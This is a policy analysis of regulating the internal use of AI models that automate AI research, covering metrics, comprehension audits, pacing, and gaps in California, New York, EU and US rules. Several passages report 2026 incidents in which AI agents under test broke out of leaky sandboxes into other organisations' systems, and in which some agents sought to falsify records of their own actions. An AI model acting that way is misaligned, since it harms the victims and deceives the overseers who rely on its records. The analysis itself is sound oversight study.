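Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for themselves. The most common reason was that selling such a model would help competitors. Another was that chips used to serve customers are not available for the company's own research. Other participants thought companies needed the revenue too much to hold a model back. If companies do keep these models for themselves, rules that apply only when a model is released would not cover the models that matter most in building successors.

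### Whether people still understand the work

The evidence about how well people understand AI's work is more concrete. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he and his colleagues were losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research done by AI. He barely looks at raw code any more. An Anthropic employee described days when everything broke and they had no idea why. These are anecdotes, but they come from people with little to gain by admitting these problems.

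Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of the same thing in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted nearly tripled. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate where the code showed traces of AI, and to 46% where it did not. But the share of changes that someone reviewed held steady at about 80% for code without such traces. Comments per line could also have dropped because the code became longer and more routine. Public projects are also only a rough guide to work inside a company such as OpenAI.

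Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised trials by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers learned a new software library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at finding faults, and on average they saved little time.

This matters for safety even if r is 1 or less, because a person who does not understand a piece of work is less likely to notice that an AI system has cheated on it or made it worse. An error in training one model can also pass into its successors, where it is hard to correct and may be impossible to detect.

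AI could also improve oversight. It keeps long records of its work, it can check other AI systems without tiring, and it could free researchers to spend more time on review. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) therefore focus on the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets, which automation could widen or narrow.

### What companies could measure

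In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics to track how far automation has gone, how fast AI is improving and how the oversight gap is changing.

| Where the data come from | Proposed metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; how often oversight systems catch an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misalignment; the yearly fall in compute needed for a given performance |
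| Staff surveys | How staff use AI and how much they think it helps; AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a training run |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; the share of AI's work with defects, by level of review; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Company records | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; what compute is used for; compute as a share of research spending; which actions AI may take without approval |

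They warn against relying on any one of these metrics. A shrinking research staff, for example, might mean that AI has replaced people or that the company is short of money. Looking at several metrics together is more informative. If AI takes a larger part in important decisions while the defects in its work increase, the oversight gap is probably growing.

Some of the metrics would be easy to produce, because companies already know how many researchers they employ and how much they spend on chips. Others would need new systems, such as software that tracks how staff spend their time, which raises privacy concerns. Companies may also regard their use of compute as a trade secret. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps combine them across the industry.

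Such data would also reduce the uncertainty about the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of their research budgets companies spend on running AI for research. They also suggest an easy way to learn whether chips are the bottleneck: ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both. The answers would be opinions, but better informed than most of what outsiders now have.

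### Comprehension audits

None of the 14 metrics directly tests whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this by asking them.

Outside auditors would first spend long enough at the company to learn how its systems work. They would then choose a piece of work, such as a change to the training method or a completed experiment, and study its code and records. The staff responsible would hear about the audit only when the auditors were ready to schedule a meeting, which would leave staff little time to cram. The meeting would resemble a thesis defence and last perhaps 90 minutes. Staff could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions for them.

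Each important aspect needs at least one person who understands it well enough, and how well depends on the subject. Staff must know the design, the code's behaviour and the research process thoroughly, and must be familiar with the results. They do not need to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often nobody can.

The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the staff can show that they understand it. After repeated failures, the team would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Staff can appeal to a review board, and the company may not punish individuals for a poor result.

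A company would need to audit only a sample of the work. If staff would fail on a quarter of the work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. But one failure is weak evidence of how common the problem is. If staff would fail on only 5% of the work, 17 audits would still find at least one 58% of the time. To tell a serious decline from an occasional lapse, the auditors would have to count failures over many audits.

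Nobody has tried the scheme at a frontier company. Few people have the skills to be auditors, and those who do may depend on the companies for income or access. Staff may also understand a piece of work in general and still miss a small act of sabotage in it. Some researchers would rather let AI check AI. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this is safe enough to replace human understanding. That is a good reason to try the audits, but a failed audit could halt important work, and the grading has no track record. Bodkin and colleagues propose starting with a pilot that has no binding consequences.

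### The case for pacing

Under measurement and audits alone, a company can still go as fast as its staff can follow. Some researchers and executives want to limit the speed itself. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider capping how far capabilities may rise within a given period, making further development conditional on safety measures, and preparing ways to pause particular research in data centres. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Lifland and colleagues to cap the compute used for research into new capabilities and to require a delay before a company may use a new model for AI research.

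Dario Amodei also called for pacing in a September 2026 essay, and his proposals included checkpoints tied to capabilities and evaluators embedded in the companies. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". This need not contradict Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop is probably still too weak to sustain itself. According to the METR note, some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only for feedback strong enough to cause runaway growth.

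The main argument for pacing is that institutions and defences cannot speed up as much as AI can. For example, AI might help design viruses and vaccines equally fast, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and administer it one person at a time. A very fast developer could also gain such a large lead that competitors, courts and governments could no longer check its power.

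However, Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that delay would postpone medical and other benefits, and that a government could abuse its power to slow development by slowing every company except its favourite. A country that slows its own developers also needs a way to verify that others are doing the same. AI might become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it does so in general, which would give society more time to respond.

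Several researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues doubted that anyone could choose the right point to act. A precise limit, such as a test score, may have little to do with the real danger, and a vague one is impossible to enforce. A limit can also be set so early that it blocks useful work, or so late that it is useless. Some of the sceptics preferred mandatory reporting, which would let governments decide as the facts became clearer.

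The present evidence supports that preference. Reporting is useful whether r is 0.5 or 2, and if the loop is weak, the reported figures would help show that no brake is needed. Piloting comprehension audits makes sense at any r, because people can lose track of slow research too. A cap on the rate of progress is much harder to defend on these grounds, because its benefit depends on a strong loop, and the best available estimate, though poor, puts the loop below the point where it would sustain itself.

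Waiting for proof is also risky. In the example with r = 2, the pace of progress takes about 20 months to double, and the equation predicts infinite quality 20 months after that. A government that started drafting a law when the doubling became obvious might finish too late. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to prepare their tools in advance and use them as evidence comes in. Governments would then need a trigger for using them, and the 15% threshold is far too uncertain to write into law. The companies would also supply the data. If a high figure could stop their research, they would have a reason to report a low one, so someone outside the company would have to be able to check it.

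## Where existing laws and agencies stop

Several public bodies already have some authority over frontier AI developers and could, in principle, check what the companies report about themselves. As of December 2026, California requires large developers to report on risks from internal use, New York is about to, and the EU's AI Act may cover internal use too. People who want new rules often claim that these bodies have no authority over a model until its release, which is therefore too simple.

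But these laws mostly require companies to describe their own judgement of the risk. None requires them to get permission before training or deploying a model. Most of the 2026 break-ins probably also fell outside California's definition of a reportable incident.

### Three gaps and a circle

Kwon and Casper looked for gaps in how four sets of rules treat internal use: the AI Act with its Code of Practice (which developers can sign as a way of complying), California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill.

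The scope of existing laws is often unclear. Laws tend to treat research and use as separate, but a company that has a model write code for its successor is using the model and doing research at the same time. If a law exempts research, the company has a reason to call the work research.

The rules also rely on assessments at fixed moments, although internal systems change constantly. A company has to keep a model it sells fairly stable for customers, but its engineers can retrain an internal model every day and connect it to new tools. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and modifies throughout February. By March the system may be able to do far more, but if the company considers each change too small to matter, the company need not report any of them until the next summary is due.

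The remaining gap is that regulators cannot see which internal systems exist. A regulator normally establishes that a law applies to a company before demanding documents. But if the law applies only to models of a certain size or ability, the regulator may need the documents to establish that it applies. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which companies to ask.

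Only a few companies can afford a training run of this size, and officials know who they are. RAISE also requires large developers to identify themselves to the state. It is much harder to find out which models a company is running internally and what they can do, and a register of companies doesn't provide that information.

### Nine months inside the company

Suppose a California company with more than $500 million in annual revenue uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model. On 1 January 2027, its engineers, some of them in New York and Dublin, start using the model to write code and run experiments. By the end of September, nobody outside the company has used it.

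Nine months is long but plausible. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and cites a 2026 METR estimate that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that took part in the Hugging Face attack.

SB 53 applies to this company well before January. The law's text, in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has started training a model and intends to use that much computation. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the company cannot stay under the threshold by shifting work into post-training. It must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights and manages catastrophic risk from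 internal use. It must then follow that framework or risk civil penalties.

During the nine months, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper describe these summaries as quarterly, which would make three, but the statute also lets the company choose "another reasonable schedule." The office does not get the test results behind the summaries, and the summaries are exempt from public-records law. The company must publish a report on the model only when it makes the model available to a third party, and outside testers do not count, so the public gets no report during the nine months.

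SB 53 never defines "extensive" internal use, which Kwon and Casper criticise, but this matters less than they suggest. The word appears in the requirement that a company describe how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model extensively. The duties to manage risk from internal use and to send summaries do not depend on it. The duty to send summaries is loose because it covers "any" assessment, so a company that has made no new assessment seems to have nothing to summarise.

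New York's law takes effect on the day the example begins, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity", and the amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two laws require identical frameworks. New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, and to renew the statement every two years.

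It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The office has broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It may therefore be able to define "extensive", or specify what a summary must contain, without waiting for the legislature.

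New York's law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A popular chatbot will always have users there, but a company could keep an internal model outside the law by keeping it away from its New York staff. Kwon and Casper also found no protection for whistleblowers in the New York law, whereas California's SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks. SB 53 has inspired a similar framework in Illinois, SB 315.

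### If the model breaks into another company

Suppose that in May the model breaks into another company's servers to finish a task, as several models did in 2026. It copies some data and causes a few million dollars of damage, but nobody is hurt.

California gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law limits that term to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

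Only one category requires no such harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happened in a test designed to elicit it.

OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face attack under this category, because its agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. The company could have argued that a few small false entries did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. No comparable deception is known in the Medicare breach or in Anthropic's break-ins, so those incidents were probably not reportable at all.

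New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. But its law defines catastrophic risk the same way California's does, so it may lead to faster reports but not many more of them.

The table shows what the company owes under each set of rules.

| Rules | Before internal use begins | During the nine months | After the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A public framework that covers internal use and the security of unreleased weights | Confidential summaries of any risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | A report within 15 days, but only if the event meets the narrow definition |
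| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A similar framework, and a disclosure statement to the new state office | Confidential quarterly summaries | A report within 72 hours if it counts as a critical safety incident |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, if they cover internal use | A safety framework and perhaps a detailed report on the model | A new assessment if the company judges that the model has changed materially | A report if the breach is serious |
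| US Executive Order 14409 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

### SB 53's first year

The public can still see little of how SB 53 works in practice. California's first anonymised report on incidents is due in January 2027 at the earliest, and the summaries of internal risk stay confidential.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing the law, treats many of the important choices as still open, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident reports. Several of its writers have since changed employer. One joined the state office that runs the scheme, and another joined Anthropic.

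The guide describes SB 53 as a way to trust companies to design their own safety practices while public bodies verify their claims, but Kwon and Casper found no independent means of verification in the law. Both descriptions have some basis. SB 53 makes it illegal to mislead the public or the state about catastrophic risk, and the threat of penalties gives companies a reason to be accurate. But officials who read a company's summary have no independent technical way to tell whether it matches what happened inside the company. Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI and ensure that it gets enough information about serious incidents.

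The public learned of the break-ins from a victim, the developers, a prime minister and the press, which gives some indication of how much the law has added so far. Companies may also have told California in confidence, but the public can't yet know whether they did.

### Does the AI Act cover internal use?

The best case that existing law goes further than critics claim comes from the EU. Pistillo sets out the arguments on both sides and concludes that the AI Act can cover most internal use, though he still calls the question open. The main argument has four steps:

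1. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service in the EU. Under Article 3(11), this includes supplying the system "for own use in the Union".
2. A system is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act. Engineers who use a model to write and run code are using a system.
3. The duties for general-purpose models start when a company places the model on the market. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer has built it into a system of its own and put that system into service.
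4. The Act therefore covers the model in the example from the day the Dublin engineers start using it, although nobody can buy it.

The third step is the easiest to challenge. A model that nobody can buy is not on the market in any ordinary sense. Recitals are also part of a law's preamble, and courts use them to interpret the articles but not to override them. Pistillo himself uses this principle to reject a broad reading of Recital 109 that would exempt more research than the articles do. A company could use it against Recital 97. The likely reply is that Recital 97 clarifies a phrase in the Act, whereas the broad reading of Recital 109 contradicts an article.

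Pistillo also replies that excluding these models would be strange, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on specialised and often weaker models but not those built on the most capable general-purpose ones.

Recital 97 also exempts a model from the duties if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company might claim this exemption for a model that only helps its researchers. The claim would be harder to make for a model that writes code for the company's products, and harder still after the model had copied other people's personal data.

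### The exemptions for research

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exemption may not cover automated AI research, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which is not exempt, and the Act defines neither term.

Pistillo looks for a test in REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, research is scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Work to develop a product or improve its manufacture is product-oriented. By analogy, training a model to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour would be scientific, while finding ways to get more work out of the company's chips would be product-oriented.

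The analogy is imperfect, because the Large Hadron Collider is clearly a scientific instrument but is not small. The purpose of research can also change, since a general discovery about how neural networks learn may be used in the next product. The company in the example would still struggle to claim the exemption, because its model does ordinary engineering as well as research, which the word "sole" probably rules out.

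Article 2(8) is a bigger obstacle to overseeing development. It excludes from the Act research, testing and development done before a company puts a system into service or places it on the market. Even on Pistillo's reading, the Act generally applies only once internal use begins. The Act might therefore not cover a model that attacked an outside system during its first tests, before anyone had put it to use.

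The Code of Practice partly fills this gap for models that the Act covers. Companies that sign it promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to continue development only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. This is the closest that any rule discussed here comes to setting a condition on development, but each company sets its own standard for what is acceptable.

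The reading of Recital 97 also affects how much regulators learn. Kwon and Casper think regulators would mainly receive the company's general safety framework for an internal model, because detailed reports on a model are due only when the company places it on the market. But if internal use counts as placing it on the market, the detailed report should be due as well. That report would have to describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models, which anyone trying to measure automated AI research would want to know.

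The company could try to avoid the Act by keeping the model away from its staff in Dublin, but that might not be enough. The Act also covers systems in other countries if their output is used in the EU, so sending the model's research results to the Dublin office could bring the model back under the Act.

### What the US government did without a new law

The main formal federal step was Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed in June. It told the National Security Agency and other agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create a compulsory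 licence.

The company in the example would have no obligations under the order. Participation is voluntary, and the review period comes before a release, which the company does not plan. It could ask the government to assess a model still under development, but would have little reason to. The Congressional Research Service also warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks.

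The government soon went further than the order, using export controls to cut off access to Fable 5, then Anthropic's latest frontier model, because of security fears. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the shutdown lasted nineteen days. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to selected organisations for two weeks, reportedly at the government's request.

Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* calls this a de facto licensing system with requirements that even the administration doesn't know. The author, a former White House staffer, states that the views are not those of OpenAI, which was one of the companies affected. Two cases in a few weeks are weak evidence of a permanent system, but a company that had just seen a competitor lose its main product for nineteen days had good reason to treat the voluntary review as compulsory.

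De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable but objects to the procedure. The White House decided to keep the review framework secret, so a developer cannot tell in advance whether its model will need a review, when the 30 days start or how to appeal. About 100 organisations had early access to restricted models, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing those organisations. Under earlier export controls, the government for decades published technical thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, and kept only its methods of assessment secret.

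The Fable case is strong evidence that agencies have some power over AI even before Congress acts. The government used a law not written for AI to take a leading product away from its users. The case is weaker evidence that agencies can oversee development, because export-control law is mainly about transfers to other countries and their citizens. That law could affect a company that shares an internal model with foreign staff, but it is poorly suited to supervising what a model does on the company's own servers. Strict review at release may also encourage companies to keep models internal for longer, since a developer can put a model to useful work before its release is approved.

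Agencies also need staff who can evaluate the systems they oversee. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the federal body with the most relevant role. Hyperdimensional reports that its new head lost the job within days and that its staff were under a stop-work order for much of the period. According to De Mooy, the administration also told it to stop publishing its assessments. Earlier agreements gave its parent agency access to major models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but did not include every frontier company.

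### Promises, prosecutions and lawsuits

In September 2026 leading developers signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, each company promised to set up "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, and to give an internal team the power to make those controls work. Each also promised to have an external auditor evaluate the controls and the team, and to have an independent board committee oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

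As Cato describes them, none of these promises depends on a release, so the accord could cover internal use more directly than the executive order does. But nobody has defined "robust". Companies also choose their own auditors, who don't need a government license. Cato regards this as an advantage because it avoids the problems of government licensing. But a company choosing its own auditor may find a lenient one easier to work with than a strict one.

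The accord's main legal force may come from consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, and a developer that publicly promises controls it does not have may be doing that. The FTC also has an inquiry under way into frontier developers. But it can enforce only the promises a company has made, and a company may promise little. A new competitor that never signed the accord has made no promise under it. Cato also complains that the accord does not specify what the government may do to a company that falls short. The government could fine the company, or use export controls again and effectively ban its product.

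Computer-crime law applies whether or not anyone has made a promise. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on computer fraud, identity fraud and wire fraud. These laws suit cases where a criminal points a model at a target, but intent is still hard to prove when a developer's agents attack a target that nobody chose.

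Civil liability is probably the broadest protection that existing law offers against harm during development. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim does not have to prove that the developer intended the harm, and it does not matter whether the model was on sale. Liability therefore gives developers a reason to be careful long before release. Cato suggests that courts might come to treat the accord as a standard of reasonable care, and that audits would help them distinguish recklessness from accident.

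But compensation comes only after the damage, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. To sue, a victim has to know that something happened and who was responsible. In the 2026 break-ins, most of the known victims had not noticed, so they could not have sued until the developer told them.

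## The case for regulating uses and leaving research alone

Liability makes a developer pay after its model has harmed someone. Many people think the law should add few requirements before a model's release. They would regulate what hospitals, banks and police forces do with AI and let companies research and train models as they like. Some of the best-known advocates of this position also want to weaken the biggest AI companies, so it is more than an industry's attempt to avoid regulation.

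### Who holds this view

In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, the computer scientist and entrepreneur Andrew Ng compared AI to the electric motor. He argued that officials can judge a blender or an electric car because they know what it is for, but cannot judge a motor without knowing its use. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, yet either could power machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. Ng thinks a model's size is a poor measure of its risk, just as horsepower is for a motor. He would regulate medical devices and loan software, and place stricter requirements on companies that reach more people.

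Ng has since softened his position. When the White House issued its executive order on frontier models in June, Ng (2026) accepted in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* that models able to find flaws in software pose a legitimate risk for now. Writing before the attack on Hugging Face, he called the order a reasonable compromise, though a close call. He also warned that a real risk makes over-regulation more tempting. Many US states, for example, require hundreds of hours of training before anyone may braid hair for money, and Ng thinks having no rule would be better.

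Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist. In January 2026 he told a UK parliamentary group, "Do not regulate research and development," according to CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026). He does want regulation where deploying AI may greatly affect people's rights. His greatest fear is that a few companies will control the AI assistants through which people get their information.

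Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), one of the first long replies to the 2023 white paper on frontier AI regulation. He argued that controls on development would concentrate power so severely that they could do more damage than the AI itself.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can call a model safe or unsafe without knowing who is using it and for what. They prioritize resilience over restriction. On this view, governments should fix vulnerable software and make dangerous biological materials harder to buy, because these measures protect people no matter who has the model.

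Between them, these authors and their allies make five arguments, and a reader can accept some without the others.

### A model does no harm until someone uses it

Howard argued that a model is a mathematical function that turns one set of numbers into another, and that it does nothing until someone connects it to a system that can act. He concluded that because a model cannot cause harm without being used, developing one "cannot be a harmful activity".

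If Howard were right, there would be no reason for even the lightest oversight of development. His starting point is nearly right, because a file of weights on a disk hurts nobody unless a thief copies it. But his conclusion also assumes that developers don't use their models while developing them. Howard defined development as training a model, and usage as making the model part of a system. The two were fairly easy to separate in 2023, but developers now train and test models by connecting them to computers and letting them work as agents, which is usage by his own definition. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did so during a test.

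Ng's argument has the same difficulty. He describes AI technology as a system that may be tested in a company's data centre before any end user can reach it. That description fits OpenAI's research model in July 2026. Ng would leave technology alone because he thinks nobody can weigh its risks without a concrete use in mind. But a hacking test is a concrete use, and an official can ask whether the sandbox is sealed.

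Someone who believes the law should regulate uses can consistently want it to cover a developer's own uses. The law would still leave alone a paper on a new training method or a student's experiment with a small model.

LeCun would answer that the break-ins were bad engineering. In October he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done what their developers asked, in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed", and that the incidents were "totally preventable". But safety rules work best against preventable accidents. Later that month LeCun told an audience in Seoul that developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, provided there are proper safety standards (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean news report). Aviation authorities regulate how companies build and test-fly jets, long before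 the jets carry passengers. If the comparison holds, the remaining question is what the standards for AI should require.

The case for regulating uses is much stronger against proposals to certify the model itself. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that certifying a model before release would require a regulator to foresee every tool and setting where it might be used, including tools not yet invented. The commentary recommends continuous evaluation in real use instead. An official who had to approve a model before training would know even less. Many harms, such as biased lending or bad medical advice, also depend on what a bank or hospital does with the model, and nothing that happened in 2026 is a reason to address those harms by regulating development.

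### The worst risks are guesses

Ng tried to estimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 100 years. A leading AI system would have to adopt a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 0.1%), the other leading systems would have to fail to notice or stop it (less than 1%), and it would have to acquire the means (less than 1%). Multiplying these upper limits gives a chance of 1 in 10 million.

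He offered this to illustrate how to estimate a risk. The method is sensible, but the answer depends completely on the guesses. If each guess were ten times higher, the risk would be a thousand times higher, or 1 in 10,000.

The first guess relied partly on the idea that advanced systems already know people want them to obey the law. The break-ins suggest that knowing this is not enough to make them obey it. The second relied on other AI systems to raise the alarm or step in. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, though most were copies of one model and Ng was thinking of separate systems. These events don't make extinction likely, but they do make such low estimates harder to defend.

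In their book *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking), because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. They also reject the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a possible grave harm without waiting for proof. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the passage and disagrees with it.

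These arguments count against early rules only if nobody has observed the harms the rules address. That was roughly true in 2023, but by the end of 2026 models under development had broken into several real organisations. A ban on training would still rely on a guess about the catastrophe that might follow, whereas a rule requiring developers to report break-ins can be justified by break-ins that have already happened.

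### How much evidence should come first

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues, including Narayanan, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They wrote that policymakers should hold the risks behind a "highly committal policy" to a high standard of evidence.

Casper and colleagues replied that many rules should come before the evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence.

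They doubt that the evidence will arrive by itself. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents might turn up in court. A good safety record can also mislead people, as the Challenger space shuttle disaster showed after nine successful launches.

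Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would help. Developers would have to register frontier systems whether or not they planned to release them, document how to shut them down, and report serious incidents. Whistleblowers would get legal protection.

They also complain that five of the 17 had not disclosed ties to companies that future rules might affect. Readers should know about those ties, but they don't affect whether the argument about evidence is sound.

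The same 17 researchers wrote about the subject again in July 2025, with three new co-authors, and this time they disclosed industry ties. They warned that tobacco companies had used inconclusive studies to hold off regulation, one of Casper and colleagues' main examples. The two sides now largely agree on disclosure, since the researchers also recommended that policymakers require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. They also recommended legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith.

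The 2025 recommendations still differ from Casper and colleagues' register in what they cover. They mostly cover products that a company sells, with tests before release and monitoring afterwards. They would produce little evidence about models that the company keeps for itself, which the register would include.

The events of 2026 support the case for the register. In 2025, a regulator who demanded strong evidence that models harm outsiders during development would have found almost none, partly because such cases were rare and partly because no outsider could look for them.

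Casper and colleagues' own case has weak points. They call the downside of registration "practically negligible" without measuring it. Their distinction between a duty to assess risks before training and a licence also blurs in practice, because the duty becomes a licence once the developer has to wait for an official to accept the assessment. Some critics fear that light rules will lead to heavy ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, but those critics doubt that policymakers respond sensibly to information.

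Other critics think gathering evidence first is too slow. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticises Amodei's earlier plan for governments to require transparency first and use what they learned to write binding rules later. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but California didn't pass SB 53, a fairly light law, until September 2025. If that took nearly three years, stricter laws may not arrive within the one or two years Amodei expected before AI became very powerful. This is a good reason to draft stricter rules early, but it doesn't settle whether to bring them into force.

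### What Newsom objected to in SB 1047

California had already debated this in 2024 over a bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to take measures before training and before deployment to prevent "critical harms" such as mass-casualty events, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024). Both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Newsom's veto message objected to how the bill selected models. He feared that covering only the largest and most expensive ones would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that coverage did not depend on whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting or to make critical decisions. Casper and colleagues cite the veto as an example of a politician demanding proof before acting, and Newsom did ask for an approach based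 on "empirical evidence and science". But he explicitly agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before it acted.

Governor Newsom accepted part of the argument for regulating uses but rejected simply waiting to act. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure and still uses training computation to determine which models are covered.

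### Rules that favour the largest companies

Ng suspects that some large companies encourage fear of AI so that governments will impose licences or reporting duties that smaller competitors cannot afford. LeCun told the UK parliamentarians that regulating research leads to regulatory capture, in which the big companies end up shaping the rules in their own favour. When several AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, asked whether they were trying to stifle competition, according to Mint's *Why are AI pioneers suddenly calling to slow down the race?*

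Figures for the cost of compliance are scarce. From the New World, a newsletter critical of AI regulation, cites an estimate that a single federal reporting rule could take a business up to 1,140 hours, more than half a year's work for one employee. At $200 an hour, that comes to $228,000, which could be hard for a start-up to afford. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for California's and New York's heavier duties, it is less than 0.05% of revenue, and even 50 such rules would take only about 2.3%.

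A threshold like this largely answers the complaint about paperwork. Ng himself supports tiers, and points out that US workplace safety rules are stricter for large employers. But he would set the tiers partly by how many people use a product. A model that never leaves the company has very few users, so his tiers would put it near the bottom.

Howard worries more that safety rules will concentrate power than that they will create paperwork. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, so he expects the rules to leave the public with a narrow service, such as a chatbot, while a few people inside the companies keep the full model. If AI becomes extremely powerful, those people will too, and everyone else will have a strong motive to steal a model, build one, or gain power at a company or agency that controls one. A licensing board would add to the problem, because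 newcomers would need its permission to compete and it could become one of the most powerful bodies in the world.

Part of this has come true. In a June 2026 thread quoted by Willison (2026), Howard complained that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research and had said it would sabotage others who tried to do the same. The companies kept their best models to themselves even though no government required a licence to develop AI in 2026. Leaving research alone therefore does not prevent the concentration Howard fears, and it makes that concentration harder for outsiders to see.

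Howard proposed that, to slow down AI that improves AI, the company with the top model should agree not to use it for frontier research, and everyone else should have access to it. He does not want to slow this research down himself and would rather open it to as many people as possible. Still, his proposal restricts internal use, and outsiders could not check compliance without some record of what the company's staff do with the model.

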